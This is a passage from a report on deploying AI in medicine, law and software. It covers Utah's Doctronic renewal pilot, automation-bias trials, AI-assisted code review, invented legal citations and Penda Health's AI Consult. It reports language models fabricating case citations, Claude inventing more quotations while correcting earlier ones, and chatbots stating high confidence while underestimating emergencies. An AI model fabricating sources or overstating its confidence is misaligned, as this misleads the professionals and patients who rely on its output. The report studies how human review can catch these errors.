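Utah is running a deployment that uses all four restrictions. Doctronic, a company that offers health advice from an AI system and video visits with doctors, signed a 12-month agreement with the state in October 2025. The state promised not to enforce certain licensing rules as long as the company follows the terms, which are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

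The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment or change an old one. Patients first prove their identity through an outside service and send a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system compares the photograph with Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent illness. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. If the records conflict or the case looks complicated, it sends the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

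The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Outside doctors and pharmacists had several more drugs removed before the pilot began.

Metformin is on the list. The same memorandum lists it as a drug for which recent kidney tests are relevant, and notes that past prescription records do not reliably contain them. The system has to ask whether the patient has completed the appropriate tests, but the agreement does not make renewal depend on the results. A patient whose kidneys have declined without symptoms could therefore answer every question truthfully and receive the same dose as before, so Example B can still occur within the permitted domain.

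Escalation would not necessarily help, because the system must first detect that something is doubtful. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96 percent of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. A rule that refers patients whenever the model reports low confidence would have caught none of the 23. Doctronic also escalates when records conflict, which is a better signal because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its answer, but in this case the records would agree.

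Doctors are supposed to find what the system misses. They review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be considerably stricter than the agreement's 250 patients overall. The list has 190 drugs, so 250 patients is little more than one per drug. If doctors found no errors among all 1,250 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400.

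Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board objected in a letter of 20 April, which the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers. In May the state's AI office considered requiring access to each patient's medical record, or a free video visit for patients without an accessible record. It instead recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their record or book the visit. A patient could decline both and still get the renewal.

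The office gave sensible reasons. By one estimate it cites, about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days without seeing a full record, and doctors often renew prescriptions in batches with little individual review. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the customer, an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and changes since the last visit matter most in long-term illness.

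Its main argument is that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a medical record would matter most. The rest of the memorandum weakens this argument. It proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, it would have the system ask about bleeding before every refill, require a doctor's visit with a kidney check at about 90 days, and release the drug only if current laboratory values are on file. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Such requirements are useful because a program can verify that a recent result exists and compare it with a limit, but the memorandum proposes none for metformin.

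The memorandum contains no figures on patient outcomes, and the office wrote that nobody can yet describe the safety of such renewals with confidence. Doctronic's proposal cites the company's own study of 500 urgent care cases, in which its treatment plans matched doctors' 99.2 percent of the time. The study did not cover renewals. The most informative result from Utah would be how often doctors disagreed with the system about drugs like metformin when the doctors had the kidney result and the system did not.

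### The American rules on decision-support software

American federal law uses two of the same restrictions to decide which software needs oversight as a medical device. Since 2016 it has exempted *clinical decision support*, software that helps with decisions about care, if the software meets several conditions. Two of these are that the software advises a health professional instead of a patient, and that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

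In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on these conditions. The 2022 version treated software that gives one specific recommendation as a device. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The exemption does not cover software that recommends treatment directly to patients, although Gizmodo reports that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary has said some software can provide health information without FDA regulation.

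Showing the basis for a recommendation helps when the basis is wrong. In Example B the source is correct, so a pharmacist would have to notice that the explanation omits the kidney result. This would be much easier if the software listed the patient facts it used, and the ones it looked for and did not find, instead of only citing its medical sources.

### Legal work without case law

Garfield.Law, a law firm in England and Wales, works almost entirely under limits on which tasks its AI may do. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors there, authorised it as the first firm to provide legal services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, from the first reminder to the papers for a hearing. The system needs the client's approval for every step, and it may not propose case law, which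 the regulator called a high-risk area for language models. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces.

The bar on case law prevents the error in Example C, since a system that cites no decisions cannot misuse one. The bar limits debt recovery less than it would most legal work, because an ordinary claim for an unpaid invoice depends on a contract, a date and an amount. English law sets the default interest on late commercial payments at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate and usually allows six years to sue, so ordinary software can check both the sum and the deadline.

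Some errors still remain. An invoice does not show that the customer refused to pay because the goods were faulty, or that the two sides settled the matter by telephone. The client knows this and can mention it at the approval step, but a client who wants to be paid may not think it relevant. A dispute over faulty goods may also depend on case law that the system cannot use, and then a solicitor has to take over.

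Legal research tools can't avoid case law, so they restrict where the model gets it. The tool searches a database of real decisions and has the model answer from the most relevant passages, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. In 2024, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested three such products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, takes its title from a claim in the companies' marketing. Depending on the product, 17 to 33 percent of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. GPT-4 without a database did worse, at 43 percent.

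The database mostly prevented invented cases, but it did much less to stop the model from misreading real ones, for instance by mistaking one side's argument for the court's ruling. Example C shows this error. Because every link led to a real decision, a lawyer had less reason to be suspicious.

Those products are now two years old. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and human lawyers. All four AI systems scored between 74 and 78 percent on a combined measure, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. The specialist tools cited more authoritative sources than ChatGPT, which could search the open web, but they were not clearly more accurate. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so they don't show how much the tools improved. They suggest that limiting a model to good sources mainly improves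 the sources it cites, and that whether its answer is right depends largely on how well it reads them.

### What a restriction costs

A refusal can seriously harm the user while having almost no consequences for the deployer. The Utah office cites an estimate that people's failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Late renewals are only one of many causes of that failure, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of Doctronic's service. But it is a reason to count a wrongly refused renewal as a harm, even though no one will file a complaint about the AI system that caused it.

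People who get a refusal may also ask somewhere else. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about their health, by OpenAI's count, so an unrestricted chatbot is easy to find. In the example of the shop's chatbot, the filter refuses 190 medical questions a day. Suppose half of those users ask another chatbot that is wrong 10 percent of the time. They receive 9 or 10 wrong answers a day, about as many as the shop's own model gave before the filter existed. The shop has nearly eliminated its errors, but the public as a whole has not benefited, and the other 95 people have no answer. If the second chatbot is better at medicine than the shop's model, though, the users who switch to it are better off.

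Doctors disagree about how bad that alternative is. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco told NPR that the advice people get from AI tools is substantially better than nothing. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School also sees value in the tools, especially before or after an appointment, but discourages people from using them to decide whether they have an emergency. A deployer could likewise let the model explain a diagnosis or suggest questions for the doctor, but have it refuse to judge urgency. The deployer would then need a filter that can detect when someone asking for an explanation is having an emergency.

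A restriction does less damage if the model directs the people it refuses to other help. Doctronic's system sends difficult renewals to a doctor instead of rejecting them. A shop's chatbot has no doctor to call on, but it can give the number of a pharmacist or an emergency line. The deployer can measure how many people reach that help, since the refusal rate alone doesn't measure this.

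## The professional as the last check

Automatic checks and restrictions let some errors through, and most deployers rely on a professional to catch the rest before the output takes effect. Like an automatic check, the professional has a recall and a false alarm rate. To catch a subtle error, the professional needs competence in the subject, enough time, the facts that decide the case and a reason to doubt the answer.

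The error gets through if any of these is missing. In Example B, a pharmacist knows that failing kidneys clear metformin too slowly, but can't apply that knowledge without the patient's test result. In Example C, a lawyer can look up the decision, but reading takes time. The housing authority's brief in Chicago cited more than 58 cases, and spending ten minutes on each would take nearly ten hours. The manager who approved the invoice function in Example A could easily have requested another customer's invoice, but had no reason to try.

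When a model is good, a reviewer rarely has a reason to doubt it. If the model is right 99 times in 100, months may pass before anyone notices a difference between a reviewer who approves everything and a careful one. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it is called *automation bias*. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

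### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians for automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered the plan as *Trust or Verify?*, and the results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

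Three doctors graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians who received wrong advice got only about 62 percent of the affected diagnoses right. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70 percent of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who did was probably larger than the averages show.

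The trial was small and used invented cases. It had no group working without AI, so it does not show how the physicians would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so even they misrated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

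*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, that did include a baseline without AI advice. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy below that baseline.

Professionals also reject or overlook good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. In cases like these, where someone has already gathered and written down the facts, letting a physician make the final decision could make the model's answer worse.

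### Programmers who review code

Experiments on programmers show a similar pattern, though less consistently. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises several. In one, 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to recommend MD5, an old method of scrambling data that is no longer secure. Warnings did not overcome their reliance on ChatGPT. In another, 47 people using an early coding model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. However, a study of 58 people found only marginal differences, and another, of 25 people, found that an assistant improved security on the harder of two problems.

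Those experiments mostly concern people writing code with a model's help. An older one, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), looked at code review. The researchers planted a security flaw, such as an SQL injection, and an ordinary bug in a code change and asked developers to review it. Afterwards they told the developers that the change contained a vulnerability and let them look again. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that many missed the flaw the first time, although it was a well-known and easy type, and that a significant share of those found it once they knew it was there. These developers had the skill to find the flaw, and everything they needed was on the screen, but they had lacked a reason to look for it.

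A model's review can supply a reason, but it also steers attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, some of them starting from a review by GPT-4. These developers kept 89 percent of the model's points and concentrated on the places it had marked. They saved no time because they had to verify its comments. Yang and colleagues, whose benchmark of 1,000 bugs was discussed earlier, note that such reviews increased the number of minor problems developers reported, but not the number of serious ones.

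Labelling code as AI-written does little by itself to improve review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked software engineers' eye movements as they reviewed code and found that they spent longer looking at the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

### When output doubles

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told each of its engineers to complete twice as many code changes per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time about 90 percent of changes were labeled as AI-written.

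Human review did not keep up with the number of changes, which rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many changes. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. If these comparisons all start from the same months, about nine times as many changes a month now go without any human review.

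Yet the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also not more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the following two weeks. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they add that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

The result is very weak evidence about security flaws. Developers revert a change when they notice that it has broken something, but the invoice function still gives customers their invoices. The change stays in place until somebody tries another invoice number and reports the flaw, perhaps years later. Even if the share of flawed changes had stayed the same, tripling the number of changes would triple the number of flaws.

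*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same shift in code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. For changes that did, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026 reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on other changes. They were therefore commenting less on human code too, and may have been reading it less closely.

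In popular open-source projects, AI agents were the only reviewers of 59 percent of the agent-written changes that had a recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. But *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers accepted many AI-written security fixes with familiar weaknesses, such as injection flaws, and rejected others over minor issues.

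### Two legal briefs

Lawyers can check in seconds whether a case exists, so when they miss an invented one, they rarely do so for lack of competence. In March 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled against Danuta Dec, a Polish citizen seeking an immigration waiver. Her lawyer, a former chief federal immigration judge, had filed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases and an invented quotation, as Bott (2026) reports in *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*.

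According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Dec v. Mullin*, she denied using AI. She said she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could not find. The judges thought this plausible, so the case may not involve a language model directly. It is better evidence about the last check, because the government's lawyers also had the brief and did not report its errors. The judges wrote that this "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

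The false citations supported the standard of review, the rule for how closely an appeals court examines the decision below. Neither side disputed that rule, so the government had nothing to gain by looking up the cases. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) notes that the court stopped short of imposing a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief, and contrasts the case with a New York bankruptcy in April, where opposing counsel noticed invented citations in an emergency motion. A deployer that counts on the other side to find mistakes is relying on someone who looks mainly where finding one would help their own case.

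In the Louisiana case described earlier, *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, the law clerk's check caught the invented quotations, but the lawyer lost the benefit of that check by filing Claude's corrections unread. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the order, in which the judge noted that the lawyer "affirmatively knew the risks". The invented quotations had also given him a specific reason to doubt Claude's work on this brief, yet he assumed its corrections had fixed the problem.

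A review covers only the version that the reviewer read. When a model revises a contract, a treatment plan or a program after approval, even to fix a fault the reviewer found, the revision can introduce new errors. The lawyer has since promised that "a human with a law degree" will check every citation and quotation just before filing, which is the right time because the check will cover the final version.

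### Having the model check the professional

The professional can instead do the work while the model looks for mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built such a system, AI Consult, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reads the record so far. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer may open, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

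*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. It prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. These figures imply that nearly half of the visits with the tool still contained a treatment error.

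Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The physicians also judged care from written notes, which the tool helps to improve, so some of the reduction may reflect better notes instead of better care. When staff called patients afterwards, 3.8 percent of the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but not significantly. Experts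 who reviewed 2,000 of the records rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when the officer had the tool. A large benefit to patients in the first two weeks is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

The benefit may have been lost when the officers decided whether to follow the advice. Experts examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

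This is the opposite of automation bias. One possible explanation is that people tend to keep whichever judgement comes first, though neither trial tested this. In Pakistan the physicians could read the model's diagnosis before settling on their own, while in Nairobi the officers had already written down a decision when the warning arrived.

Having the model check the professional instead has a clear advantage for a deployer, because an error the model overlooks leaves the patient no worse off than without the model. It is also cheap, at about 4 US cents per patient in the trial. But it does not save the professional any work, as the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. A company that bought a model to reduce the number of professionals it needs will not achieve that by using it to check them.

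### Improving human review

A deployer can have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the model's. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, and a pharmacist judged 80 percent of such questions correctly and independently. If she answers first and the system then compares the answers, 10 of the 50 errors go undetected. If she sees the model's answer first and defers to it half the times she would have disagreed, her recall falls from 80 to 40 percent and 30 errors go undetected. Answering first means she has to answer every question herself, so a deployer may want to reserve this for the decisions that could do the most harm. For code, a deployer can simply hide the AI reviewer's comments until the human has read the change.

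The deployer can also make verification easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations of a model's reasoning do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Evidence from outside the model is more useful than the model's own explanation. A reviewer of the legal brief needs the paragraph from the decision next to the claim, with the name of the judge who wrote it. A reviewer of the invoice function needs the result of an attempt to open a stranger's invoice.

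Telling reviewers what to look for can work much better than a general warning. In an experiment with 150 participants, *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. A checklist brought no significant further gain, even when tailored to the flaws in the code.

Warnings about particular answers also show promise. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating generated by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.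 The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than the mistakes that models tend to share.

Planting errors is also useful outside trials, as one of the few ways to measure reviewers' recall in daily work. Suppose a deployer slips 60 known errors into a few months of output and the reviewers catch 42. Their estimated recall is 70 percent, though with only 60 planted errors the true figure probably lies between 58 and 80 percent. If the reviewers also found 28 genuine errors in that time, the best estimate is that there were 40 and that 12 reached users. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. How often reviewers catch a planted tenfold overdose doesn't show how often they would catch Example B. The deployer must also remove any planted errors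 the reviewers miss before they reach a patient or a court. Knowing that the test is running gives reviewers a constant reason to doubt the output, which may be as useful as the measurement.

### What liability adds

Professionals are usually liable for the work they sign, which gives people a reason to check it and to pay for checking. Liability can also compensate people harmed by an error. But a penalty comes only after somebody has found the error by other means, and the threat of a penalty does not give a reviewer more time or the missing test result.

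Court filings are a good test because the duty is clear and judges have enforced it in public for years. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, wrote that invented citations had become an even greater problem despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges, and showed no sign of easing. By mid-2026, filings with such errors had increased eightfold in a year, according to Damien Charlotin's figures in The Straits Times. Penalties have plainly not been enough, but the increase does not show that they have no effect, because more people were using AI and more were looking for its mistakes.

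The size of the penalties may be part of the reason. The Louisiana lawyer paid $1,000, less than two hours' work at the rate the court allowed in *Flycatcher*. In a Mississippi case with larger penalties, a judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides for citing cases that do not exist. She fined four of them $8,000 in total and barred two from her court for two years. She said the case illustrated the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp" for other lawyers' work.

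A deployer can put a professional in the same position by setting the workload and having the professional sign off on the results. A doctor who has 30 seconds to review each AI-drafted renewal is liable for errors that can't be found in that time, and the company that set the pace has less reason to slow it down. Liability works better when it also falls on whoever decides how much time and information the reviewer gets. Even then, the patient in Example B can claim only if someone connects the harm to the dose, and a doctor may attribute the decline to the patient's failing kidneys.
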